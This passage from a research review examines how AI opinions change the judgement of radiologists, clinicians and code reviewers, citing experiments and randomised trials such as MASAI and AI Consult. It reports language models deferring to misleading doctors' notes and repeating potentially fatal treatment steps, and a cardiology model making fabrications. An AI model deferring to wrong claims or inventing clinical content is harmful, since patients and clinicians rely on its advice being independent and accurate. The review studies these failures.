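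Adding doubt about the doctor to the prompt worked surprisingly well. Lopez and colleagues tested three versions on GPT-5 without reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. One added a sentence before the notes in which the doctor admitted a lack of confidence, one told the model that the doctor was inexperienced, and one did both. All three versions largely restored the right diagnoses that misleading notes had removed from the lists, and none reduced the benefit of the expert's notes. For GPT-5 and Gemini, however, they did little to put the right diagnosis at the top of the list.

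The statement of doubt would have to go on every note, because a doctor who is confidently wrong will not think to add it. It also helped less with the most dangerous advice. With these changes, the share of potentially fatal steps that the three models repeated in at least one run fell only from 29.6% to 23.5% on average, and one version raised GPT-5's share from 40.7% to 51.9%.

Roy and colleagues tried a different instruction, telling the Claude models to verify automated findings against the image. Haiku 4.5 then abandoned 50.0% of its correct answers when shown a false finding attributed to an automated tool, down from 83.3%, but the sample was too small to be sure of the effect. They did not test the instruction on claims attributed to a radiologist, which were harder to resist.

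Repeated sampling runs the checker many times and keeps only the advice that appears in most runs. Across all 21 settings, an average of 32.1% of the potentially fatal steps appeared in at least one of 20 runs, but only 5.3% appeared in more than half. The same filter kept 73.1% of the expert's helpful steps. This comparison overstates the filter's benefit, because a single run would contain fewer harmful steps than 20 runs combined. The filter also removes only advice that a model gives occasionally. GPT-4o repeated 29.6% of the potentially fatal steps in more than half of its runs, so a majority vote would have kept them.

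## Experiments on how the AI's opinion changes the person's judgement

An AI system can read a case independently and still make the final decision worse, because a person has to decide whether to accept its opinion. The person benefits from accepting correct opinions and rejecting wrong ones. Researchers test how well professionals do this by giving them cases with known answers and AI advice that is sometimes wrong.

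### Wrong suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Rated correctly after a right suggestion | Rated correctly after a wrong suggestion |
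|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These gaps are not measured against readings made without AI, so they combine the harm from wrong suggestions with the help from right ones. A wrong rating also doesn't always change the woman's care, since neighbouring categories can lead to the same decision. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds that the figures do not apply directly to clinical practice because the AI system was simulated.

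In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (2025), nine readers checked 20 brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery, once with AI marks and once without. On scans where the AI had marked something harmless, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the marks and in 7 of 30 with them. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the marks.

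*Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* (2025) tested medical students and doctors on diagnosing ear infections, with advice that was right 86% of the time. The students, followed by the least experienced doctors, were the most likely both to follow wrong advice and to ignore right advice. Their main difficulty seems to have been telling good advice from bad.

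Experienced readers can also gain a lot from advice. When AI acted as a second reader to detect collapsed lungs, emergency specialists improved by 42.6 percentage points on subtle cases, according to *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* (2026). Keeping the AI away from experts to protect them would therefore mean giving up gains like this.

### When the software marks nothing

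A detection program that fails to mark a cancer can mislead a film reader as much as one that puts a mark in the wrong place. In *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) gave 20 British film readers 60 cases, half of them cancers, with the marks of a computer-aided detection program. All 20 knew the program from an earlier trial, in which it had failed to mark about 30% of the cancers. In the new set it failed to mark 20 of the 30 cancers, and nobody told the readers. They did surprisingly badly, so the researchers gave the same films, without marks, to 19 other readers.

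| What the program did with the cancer | Recalled by readers with the marks | Recalled by readers without them |
|---|---|---|
| Marked the right place (10 cancers) | 81% | 90% |
| Marked only other places (11 cancers) | 53% | 66% |
| Marked nothing (9 cancers) | 21% | 46% |

The researchers could not assign readers to the two groups at random, and the groups seem to have differed. In the first row, readers with the marks recalled fewer cancers even when the program had found them, though that difference could be due to chance. If the groups differed by nine points on every kind of cancer, missing marks would account for about 16 of the 25 points in the last row. Excluding six cancers that were probably invisible on the films, the figures for unmarked cancers are 33% with the program and 54% without it.

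Alberdi and colleagues offer two explanations. Readers may have stopped searching early when they saw no marks, or they may have taken the absence of a mark as a sign that a doubtful feature was harmless. The second habit is fairly rational, since the program put marks on most healthy mammograms and an unmarked film was therefore more likely to be normal. It also helped readers recognize healthy cases. Readers with the program correctly passed 94% of the unmarked healthy cases, compared with 88% for readers without it.

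The readers were told to study the films before looking at the program's marks. This evidently did not protect them, perhaps because they did not have to write down a decision until they had seen both. They were also slow to notice that the program had become less reliable. Only ten of the 20 completed a questionnaire afterwards. Four of those ten thought the program had missed the usual share of cancers, and five found its marks more useful than before because fewer of them were distracting.

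An average can hide effects of this kind. In the earlier trial, 50 readers judged 180 mammograms with and without the program, and it made no significant difference overall. *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues, 2013) reanalysed the data by ranking readers on their unaided sensitivity plus specificity. With the program, the 44 lower-ranked readers caught 1.6 percentage points more of the 45 easier cancers, while the six best readers caught 14.5 points fewer of the 15 difficult ones.

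This suggests that skill gives less protection than the experiments with wrong suggestions imply. The program had failed on most of the difficult cancers, and the best readers had the most room to do worse on those. But the 95% interval for their loss is wide, from 3.4 to 25.7 points, and the researchers chose the groups after looking at the data. Readers who rank highest in one session also tend to do somewhat worse in another, although Povyakalo and colleagues think this had little effect on the result.

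### Starting from a list of faults

Code reviewers, too, can neglect parts of the code that an automated review does not cover. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) planted 48 faults, including duplicated code, misleading documentation and logic errors, in 12 small programs. Twenty-nine developers completed 72 reviews. A third of these started from scratch, a third started from a review by GPT-4, and a third started from a review listing every planted fault, which the researchers wrote but presented as automated.

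| | From scratch | Starting from GPT-4's review | Starting from the complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted faults already listed | None | 42% on average | 100% |
| Planted faults in the final review | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | Usually 100% |
| Issues of any kind per review | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Different lines with a comment, all reviews | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Average time | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |

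Developers who started from GPT-4's reviews kept 89% of the points in them, so they reported more issues than developers who started from scratch. The extra issues were mostly minor. Two outside developers rated severity from 1 to 3, and the extra issues from GPT-4 averaged 1.6, compared with 2.2 for the planted faults. GPT-4 missed some serious faults, such as a converter that used base 8 instead of base 16 for hexadecimal numbers.

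The list GPT-4 gave the developers contained 42% of the planted faults. If they had searched as well as before, and if their misses had been independent of GPT-4's, they would have reported about 71% (42% plus half of the remaining 58%), but they reported about 50%. Overlap may explain part of the shortfall, since GPT-4 probably listed faults the developers would have found anyway. But they also commented on fewer different lines and mostly stayed near the places GPT-4 had pointed to, which suggests they searched less.

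Developers given the complete review, which represents what a much better checker might produce, reported nearly all the planted faults. They saved no time, because they still had to read each comment and check it against the code. The time differences in the table could be due to chance, but none of them suggests a saving. The developers were also no more confident in their reviews. Tufano and colleagues recommend showing the automated review only after the person has finished their own, though they did not test that order.

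### Recording an answer first

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested the effect of when people see the AI's output. Nineteen veterinary radiologists examined 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's output together with the image. The other eight recorded provisional answers before seeing the output, and could then revise them.

When the AI flagged a finding, radiologists who saw the flag from the start reported that finding 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who answered before seeing it. The next table covers the findings where the researchers expected experts to agree, because the answer key is most reliable for those.

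| | AI visible from the start | Answer recorded first |
|---|---|---|
| **AI right:** accuracy | 96% | 94% |
| False alarms | 4% | 6% |
| Misses | 11% | 8% |
| **AI wrong:** accuracy | 62% | 66% |
| False alarms | 41% | 36% |
| Misses | 27% | 25% |

Radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's output were two points less accurate when the AI was right and four points more accurate when it was wrong. At those rates, showing the output from the start gives better accuracy whenever the AI is right more than two thirds of the time. However, the advantage of showing it from the start came entirely from fewer false alarms. Radiologists who answered first missed slightly fewer findings whether the AI was right or wrong, which matters more if the second reading is meant to catch misses. All these differences are uncertain because there were so few radiologists.

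A little arithmetic explains why committing first reduces both useful and harmful influence. Take a yes-or-no question on which the person and the AI disagree, so that one of them must be right. Let a be the share of disagreements in which the AI is right, s the chance that the person switches to a right AI answer, and t the chance of switching to a wrong one. The average gain per disagreement is:

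a × s − (1 − a) × t

Suppose the AI is right in 60 of 100 disagreements, and the person switches to its answer in half of those and in 30% of the others. The person then corrects 30 errors and introduces 12, a net gain of 18. If committing to an answer first halves both switching rates, the gain falls to 9. If the AI were right in only 30 of the 100, the person would lose 6 correct answers overall, and committing first would reduce that loss to 3. Committing first shrinks the AI's effect but doesn't turn a loss into a gain, which requires a design that helps the person tell right advice from wrong.

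Once people have answered, they resist switching for reasons that have little to do with whether the AI is right. Switching means reopening a case they thought was finished. Fogliato and colleagues also cite research in which people found it hard to reverse their decisions and regretted reversals more, even when the outcome was better. If people see the AI's mark before they answer, however, it can influence where they look and how they interpret a doubtful sign. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) analysed pathology diagnoses as a weighted average of the person's own judgement and the AI's, and found a moderate pull towards the AI. Answering before seeing the AI's opinion would lower the AI's weight in that average.

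The eight radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's opinion changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers. That was about 5% of the answers on which they had disagreed with the AI, even though the AI was more accurate overall. They also found the AI less useful than the other group did. The extra step added no time, as both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image.

Experiments on whether laypeople should answer before seeing the AI's advice have produced mixed results. Fogliato and colleagues cite one in which answering first reduced reliance on wrong advice, one in which it slightly improved accuracy, and one in which it had no detectable effect. The Everett trial also found no clear difference between doctors who saw the AI's analysis first and those who saw it second.

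People may also recognise that an opinion is wrong, or right, without changing their own answer. In *EduPanel* (2026), Dong, Lin and Lee had 12 experts score teaching videos and then showed them an AI system's scores, some of which the researchers had altered to be wrong. The researchers told the experts to verify the scores, not copy them. The experts disagreed with 44% of the altered scores and 10% of the sound ones, so they could partly tell which were wrong. But they revised their own scores about as often when the AI's score was wrong (21%) as when it was sound (17%).

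The experts still became slightly more accurate after seeing the unaltered scores. Their average error on a five-point scale fell from 0.87 to 0.73, although the improvement was only 0.05 to 0.10 when the researchers used answer keys that the AI had not influenced. Some of the improvement may also have come from scoring the videos a second time. In one video, all 12 experts had accepted an explanation that placed the copying of DNA in the wrong phase of the cell cycle, and the AI caught the mistake.

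### Showing only the disagreements

Once a person has recorded an answer, the software can compare it with the AI's and show only the differences. None of these experiments tested such a display, but the veterinary results suggest it could hide most of the AI's output with little loss to the radiologists. The AI disagreed with their first answers on roughly one finding in eight, and nearly all their revisions concerned those disagreements.

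Hiding agreement might also prevent false reassurance. In the same experiment, radiologists who saw the AI's flags from the start wanted a colleague's opinion on 1% of the findings that both they and the AI reported, compared with 3% for radiologists who answered first. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026) asked radiology trainees why they had changed their assessments after seeing AI output. When only their confidence had changed, the main reason they gave was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement.

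Some reassurance would remain, because people would soon learn that an empty screen means the AI agrees. Showing only disagreements also cannot reveal errors that both readers made. And it would not make people more willing to switch, when the veterinary radiologists gained so little from the AI mainly because they were reluctant to do so.

### Saying that the opinion came from an AI

People sometimes distrust an AI's opinion too much. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026), Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues reversed the usual roles and had four radiologists check first readings by an AI system or by other radiologists. The cases came from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. The researchers randomized the source of each first reading and whether the second reader knew it. One of them works for the company that makes the AI system.

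Second readers had about twice the odds of overturning a wrong opinion when it came from the AI. Most of these corrections removed false alarms. Final decisions were still less accurate when the AI had read first (80.8% against 85.0%), because the AI had raised more false alarms.

The doubled odds do not necessarily show that radiologists judge AI more harshly, because the AI and the human readers made different mistakes, and some of the AI's were easy to recognise. Second readers rejected 63% of its false alarms on large, harmless calcifications, for instance, but only 21% of those on benign masses. Roy and colleagues describe an experiment by Gaube and colleagues that avoided this problem by giving clinicians the same advice, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. Wrong advice lowered the clinicians' accuracy, and the label made no difference.

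In the mammography experiment, second readers corrected an error in 19.1% of readings when they knew that the first reader was an AI, compared with 13.6% when they did not. A reader who knows which system made a mark can allow for its typical mistakes, which changing the order does not make possible. The four radiologists had received a summary of the system's accuracy and common errors before they started, so a label alone might help less.

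Second readers also dismissed 13 correct AI flags on cancers, but none of the cancers flagged by human first readers. Across the whole experiment, second readers found 20 cancers that the first reader had missed, so the 13 dismissals cancelled much of that gain. The dismissed tumours were mostly small or subtle. Sossavi and colleagues suggest that the many false alarms may have tired the readers, or that the boxes around the tumours were too large or too small to draw attention. Readers knew the source of the flag in seven of the dismissals and did not know it in six, so disclosure does not appear to have caused them, although 13 cases are too few to reveal a modest effect.

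The radiologists may have been more alert than usual because cancer was so common in the set. They also lacked the women's earlier mammograms, which normally help readers recognise harmless features. The difference in correction rates between knowing and not knowing the source is more reliable than the rates themselves.

### Showing the evidence

An AI system can also support its opinion with sources, which should help people check it. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 46 physicians, who each answered 16 multiple-choice questions about skin disease. After each answer, the physician saw an AI system's answer with passages from guidelines and a textbook, judged whether each passage supported the AI's answer, and could then revise their own.

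The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% when they reconsidered the questions with AI. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. No group reconsidered the questions without AI, so some of the improvement may come from reconsidering the questions rather than from the AI.

Chanda and colleagues separated useful from false reliance by looking at cases where only the physician or only the AI was right. Physicians switched to the AI's answer 64.3% of the time when they were wrong and the AI was right, and 35.4% of the time when they were right and the AI was wrong. These are the switching rates in the formula above, and both depended strongly on whether the physician thought that at least one passage supported the AI's answer.

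| | Switched to a right AI answer | Switched to a wrong AI answer |
|---|---|---|
| At least one passage seemed to support it | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 15 of 23 (65.2%) |
| No passage seemed to support it | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 2 of 25 (8.0%) |

Apparent support was a useful clue, because the AI was right in 84% of the disagreements where a passage seemed to support its answer and in 67% of the others. But when physicians saw support, they followed wrong answers almost as readily as right ones. They often could not tell whether a passage established the answer or only concerned the right disease or drug. Their scepticism about unsupported answers led them to keep 23 right answers of their own, but also 33 wrong ones.

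The researchers did not vary the passages at random, so the table does not prove that the passages caused the switching. A physician who already found the AI's answer convincing may have been more inclined to see support for it. The figures for wrong AI answers also rest on only 48 decisions. But Chanda and colleagues cite similar findings from other research. Citations increased laypeople's trust even when researchers had picked them at random, and heat maps made radiologists quicker to accept both right and wrong diagnoses.

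All of these physicians had committed to an answer first, yet they switched far more often than the veterinary radiologists. The tasks were very different, but one likely reason is that the physicians had to examine the evidence for the AI's answer before they could continue. Evidence can therefore overcome people's reluctance to change an answer they have committed to, but it also makes wrong answers more persuasive. Chanda and colleagues propose, but have not tested, telling users when the search for sources went badly and whether a passage proves the answer or is only about the same subject.

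### Warnings and other nudges

A nudge is a small change in how people receive information that leaves them free to decide. The simplest nudge here is a warning that the AI makes mistakes, and stronger warnings seem to work better. In *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* (2023), telling people beforehand about the software's benefits or drawbacks did not change how much they relied on it. A stronger warning with fuller instructions reduced over-reliance, and a third experiment with rarer targets had a similar result.

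*Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (2026) also reports a benefit from warning people, based on three experiments in which they classified tissue samples. The researchers invented the diseases, the images and the AI system so that earlier knowledge could not influence the results. This makes the effect of the warning easier to isolate, but a professional with years of training may respond differently.

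A general warning, like committing first, gives no information about which particular opinion is wrong. According to the Radiological Society of North America, Dratsch has suggested a more specific measure, showing the probability the AI gives to each output. He also suggests teaching users how the system reasons and making them feel accountable for their decisions. His own experiment tested none of these measures.

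The veterinary experiment gives some reason to doubt that probabilities are enough. The radiologists could see the AI's score for every finding, and a red triangle appeared when the score reached 60%. Those who saw the output from the start reported 20% of the findings that scored just below 60% and 48% of those that scored just above it. Among those who answered before seeing the output, the figures were 25% and 40%. The scores just above and below 60% were almost the same, so the larger increase in the first group suggests that the triangle influenced them more than the number beside it.

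## Randomised trials in live medical care

In the experiments described so far, researchers chose the cases and knew the answers, and no patient's care depended on the result. Randomised trials in live care can show whether patients do better when AI is involved. Few such trials exist, and *Augmentation or erosion?* finds the strongest evidence in breast screening and colonoscopy. The main screening trial, MASAI, used AI for both triage and prompts. AI Consult, a system in Kenyan clinics, is closer to a pure checker.

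### One radiologist or two

MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to AI-supported reading or the usual reading by two radiologists. In the AI-supported group, the AI system Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the mammograms that scored 10, about 7% of the total, and one radiologist read nearly all the rest.

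The radiologists saw the score in their worklist and on the screen as they read. For scores of 8 and above, the system marked suspicious areas. The radiologists were instructed to switch these marks on only after looking through the images themselves, and to recall every woman in the highest-scoring 1% unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found and the workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the interval cancers, which are those found between screenings.

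| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the AI group. The researchers mainly wanted to know whether this reduction led to more interval cancers, so they designed MASAI as a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance. They set the margin at 20% more interval cancers, a risk they accepted in return for less reading. At the control group's rate, that would mean about one more interval cancer for every 2,800 women.

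The interval cancer rate in the AI group was 0.88 times the rate in the control group, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The whole interval lies below 1.20, so AI-supported reading passed the test. But the interval includes 1, so the trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) nevertheless presents the result as a 12% reduction. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (2026), a position paper by an expert panel, calls the 12% reduction non-significant.

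The higher sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. AI-supported reading found 76 more cancers at screening, but the published rates correspond to only about 11 fewer interval cancers afterwards (about 82, compared with 93 in the control group). Even at the favourable end of the 95% interval, the reduction would be about 33. Two randomly assigned groups of this size should contain similar numbers of tumours, so most of the 76 extra cancers would probably not have become interval cancers. Some would have turned up at the next screening or later, some might never have harmed the woman, and chance may explain part of the difference.

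The types of cancer suggest that many of the extra detections were worthwhile. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive, and the increase was mainly in small tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes. Low-grade ductal carcinoma in situ, the kind most likely to be harmless, was no more common in the AI group than in the control group.

### What MASAI cannot separate

The two groups differed in several ways. In the AI group, most mammograms had one human reader instead of two, that reader knew the AI's score, the more suspicious images came with marks, and the instructions favoured recall for the top 1%. Any of these differences could have contributed to the extra cancers found. To isolate the effect of a blind second reader, a trial would need the same human first reading in both groups. In one group, an AI system would then judge the images independently, and any disagreements with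 the human reader would go to arbitration. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* contrasts MASAI with ScreenTrustCAD, in which the radiologists could not see the AI's results.

In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023) explain that they wanted to use the bias AI introduces, which a blind design would have prevented, to advantage in the MASAI trial. They expected radiologists to raise fewer false alarms when they knew cancer was unlikely, and to miss fewer cancers when they knew it was likely.

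They concluded that this had caused no harmful automation bias, because the false-alarm rate did not rise. That rate covers only half the risk, since a radiologist who relaxes on seeing a low score causes misses, which show up later as interval cancers. The 2026 results limit how much harm this could have done overall, but they do not rule out harm for low-scoring mammograms, because extra cancers detected among the high-scoring ones could have offset it.

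The scores separated the women well by cancer risk. Among the first 39,996 women in the AI group, 208 of the 244 cancers found were in mammograms that scored 10, and only six were among the 30,464 that scored 1 to 7. Six is a minimum because only one radiologist read each of those low-scoring mammograms, and that radiologist already knew the score was low.

Radiologists rejected most of the system's strongest flags, despite their instructions. They recalled 189 of the first 490 women in the highest-scoring 1%, and 136 of those 189 had cancer. Recalling the other 301 would have increased total recalls in the AI group by about a third. Lång and colleagues could not yet tell how many of the 301 had a cancer that the radiologists had dismissed, because the follow-up was not finished.

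Radiologists using the AI system found 20% more cancers in the first 80,000 women and 29% more in the whole trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists learned to work with the system or came to trust it more, though chance could also explain the difference. All the readings took place at one unit in Malmö, with one AI system and one make of X-ray machine, and most of the radiologists were experienced. A service with less experienced readers might not get the same results, particularly where one person reads alone.

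### A checker inside the patient record

AI Consult leaves the work to the clinician and comments on it. Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, developed it with the supplier of its electronic records. Most of Penda's clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a supervised internship. They treat a wide range of conditions without a specialist nearby.

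In the first version, introduced in 2024, clinicians had to press a button to get feedback, and they did so in only about 60% of visits. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026) reports a physician panel's review of 1,469 records from that period. Clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62% of cases. The panel found harmful advice in 115 cases (7.8%), and in 67 of these the advice ended up in the final record. In 118 other cases, the tool's advice led clinicians to remove a risk that was present in their original notes.

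Penda's own quality team had earlier audited 100 cases and found no unsafe advice. If 7.8% of all advice had been harmful by the team's standards, the chance of finding none in 100 cases would have been well below 1%. So unless the tool or the cases had changed, the two sets of reviewers probably judged harm differently.

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe the second version, which runs without the clinician pressing a button. When the clinician moves on from one of the main fields in the record (the patient's complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis or medicines), the software sends everything entered so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o. GPT-4o returns a colour, a reason for it and a suggested action. Green appears as a tick, and yellow as a bell that the clinician can open or ignore. Red opens a window that the clinician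 must acknowledge before continuing, though they can leave the record unchanged.

The designers had trouble deciding when the check should run. They first considered running it when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan, and taking it back was awkward. Checking too early produced comments on unfinished notes. In one test version, acknowledging a red alert triggered another check of the field the clinician was still filling in, which could produce one red alert after another. When many clinicians used the tool at once, responses became too slow to be useful, and engineers had to rework the software to bring the average response time below three seconds.

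Setting the threshold for an alert was just as difficult. Early versions raised too many red alerts about details missing from the patient's history. The alerts asked for reasonable information, but providing all of it would have required too great a change in how Penda's clinicians worked, so the designers relaxed the threshold. Missing vital signs, such as temperature and pulse, could still trigger a red alert. The designers set these thresholds by rewriting the instructions to GPT-4o and adding examples of each alert colour.

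The AI has access to the clinician's diagnosis only in the checks that run after it is entered. In those checks it may defer to the diagnosis, since GPT-4o deferred heavily to doctors' notes in the experiment by Lopez and colleagues. Neither of the two studies of the second version measured deference.

### Fewer errors on the record

Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits in early 2025. Penda had randomly given half the clinicians at each of 15 clinics access to the tool, which also checked the other clinicians' records without showing them the results. A panel of 108 physicians then rated a random sample of 5,666 records without knowing which group each came from.

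Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors, or one fewer for every 18 visits, and 13% fewer treatment errors, or one fewer for every 14 visits. These figures imply that the physician raters found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it. These rates are very high and depend on a demanding standard that the raters did not apply consistently. Two physicians rating the same record agreed only moderately better than chance on whether it contained an error. OpenAI funded the study, selected the raters and employed several of the authors.

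At first, the tool had little effect by itself. In the opening weeks, 35 to 40% of visits ended with an unresolved red alert, both in the group whose clinicians could see the alerts and in the group whose clinicians could not. Penda then appointed colleagues to coach the clinicians with access and showed each clinician how often they left red alerts unresolved. The share of visits ending with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% in their group and stayed at 40% in the other. The reduction in treatment errors was 4% in the first month, too small to distinguish from chance, and 13% in the period with coaching.

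Clinicians with the tool also began to trigger fewer alerts. The share of their visits in which the first check of any field came back red fell from 45% to 35%, with no such fall in the other group. Korom and colleagues see this as evidence that clinicians were learning. It may also mean that the clinicians had learned what to write to avoid a red result.

The physicians found a treatment error in 34% of the visits where the last treatment check was green, and in 68% where it was red. Even allowing for disagreement among the raters, the checker probably missed many errors.

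The two deaths that staff reported as possible safety problems show what a checker might prevent. In the group without access, a young adult with chest pain died after the system had raised several red alerts that the clinician could not see. In the group with access, an infant with low oxygen levels died after red alerts recommending oxygen. That visit took place in the first weeks, when alerts did not always appear, and it is unclear whether the clinician saw them.

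### The trial of patient outcomes

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), then tested whether patients benefited. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency care, and harm such as a missed diagnosis or death. Six Kenyan family physicians decided which cases counted as treatment failures, without knowing which group the clinician was in.

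| | Quality study (Korom and colleagues) | Randomised trial (Agweyu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Records rated by physicians | 5,666 | 2,000 |
| Diagnosis, with AI | 16% fewer errors | Odds of a better rating 1.74 times as high |
| Treatment, with AI | 13% fewer errors | Odds of a better rating 1.71 times as high |
| Patient outcome | Not feeling better after about a week: 3.8% with AI, 4.3% without | Treatment failure within 14 days: 2.2% with AI, 2.0% without |

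Neither difference in patient outcomes was statistically significant. In the trial, the raw failure rate was slightly lower for clinicians without AI, but the adjusted odds ratio was 0.77 (95% interval 0.55 to 1.08), which favours AI. The results probably differ in direction because the two groups drew patients from the clinics in different proportions. One clinic, Zimmerman, supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group and 9% of those in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and between clinicians, the range is from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients with AI to one more.

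The physicians also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They judged 91.8% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4.2% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The physicians considered the clinician's choice justified in only 28.4% of cases. The review did not include visits without a red alert, so it does not measure how many errors the checker missed.

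Other randomised trials from 2026 are further from live checking. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* tested AI feedback with 97 participants but used written cases, as the Everett trial did. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, a model assisted general cardiologists instead of checking their finished work. The cardiologists' assessments contained fewer errors overall with its help, but they reported clinically significant fabrications in 6.5% of its responses. As of early 2026, MASAI was the only randomised trial of AI-supported reading in breast screening with published results, according to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*.

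### Better notes without measurably better outcomes

The simplest explanation for the Kenyan results is that treatment failure was too rare for the trial to detect a small benefit. Agweyu and colleagues planned the trial to detect a fall from 2% to 1%, a much larger effect than the quality study suggested. If every treatment failure came from a treatment error, and preventing 13% of the errors prevented 13% of the failures, the failure rate would fall from 2.0% to about 1.75%. Detecting that fall would take about 134,000 patients under the trial's assumptions about statistical power and clustering. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, gives a similar figure of 139,000 in Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026). The trial therefore rules out a large benefit but provides little evidence about a small one.

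Clinicians' failure to act on alerts probably reduced any benefit further. The trial used no incentives to follow the advice, whereas Penda had coached clinicians heavily during most of the quality study. The trial also began four days after that study ended, so some clinicians in the control group may have just spent weeks learning from the tool, making the groups harder to compare. But these reasons cannot explain the whole gap, because physicians rated the AI group's notes clearly higher in the same trial.

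Many of the errors may also cause little harm within 14 days. About 60% of the patients had a feverish or infectious illness, and many such illnesses clear up even with the wrong treatment. Other errors cause harm later. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told Michigan Public that she had thought a four-month-old boy had a cold. A yellow alert about his heart rate led her to listen to his chest, and a specialist then confirmed a heart defect. If she had sent him home, the mistake might not have been discovered within 14 days.

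Patients' behaviour can make good care look worse. In the quality study, 12.3% of patients given only medicines the physicians judged appropriate sought care elsewhere, compared with 7.9% of those given inappropriate ones. Korom and colleagues suggest that patients were reacting to whether they got the medicine they felt they needed. A checker that stops unnecessary antibiotics could therefore lead more patients to return, and the trial counted a return with unresolved symptoms as a failure.

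The notes may have improved more than the care. By the end of the quality study, clinicians with the tool typically wrote notes of 600 characters, compared with 490 for the others. A fuller note can make the same decision look better justified. Korom and colleagues also used GPT-4.1 as a rater, and its ratings showed a 22% reduction in treatment errors, compared with 13% in the physicians' ratings. The researchers acknowledge that clinicians who write for one language model may score better with another.

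The trial's more specific measures support this doubt. Among patients with a fever, 42% received correct antibiotic treatment with AI and 46% without it. Clinicians with AI newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7% of adults and started treatment in 17% of those newly diagnosed, compared with 5.5% and 24% for clinicians without AI. Chance could explain all three differences, but none suggests a benefit from AI. Results for malnourished children were slightly better with AI.

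*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) examined the gap between notes and care more directly, at two clinics in Nigeria. Health workers could revise their plans after feedback from a language model. The study compared each patient's plans before and after the feedback, so it was not a trial with separate groups. The workers changed their prescriptions for more than half of the patients. Academic physicians who read only the notes preferred the revised plans, but physicians at the clinics saw little or no improvement in diagnosis or treatment.

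Laboratory tests gave a check independent of anyone's opinion of the notes. After the feedback, health workers ordered fewer malaria tests that came back negative, but more anaemia and urinary infection tests that did. They did not detect significantly more cases of the conditions tested. These tests and the on-site physicians' judgement are better evidence about care than a reading of the notes, because a physician reading a note depends on the same text as the AI checker. If the health worker never noticed or recorded a symptom, neither can detect the omission.

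## Screening studies that replace or back up the second human reader

In the Swedish MASAI trial, the radiologists could see the AI's score, so the results do not show what an independent AI reader would add. Other screening studies come closer to showing this. They keep the first human reading and either replace the second reader with an AI system or run the AI after both people have finished. None of the studies below randomly assigned women to the arrangements, but most compared two arrangements on the same mammograms, so differences between the women cannot explain those results.

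### What arbitration removed

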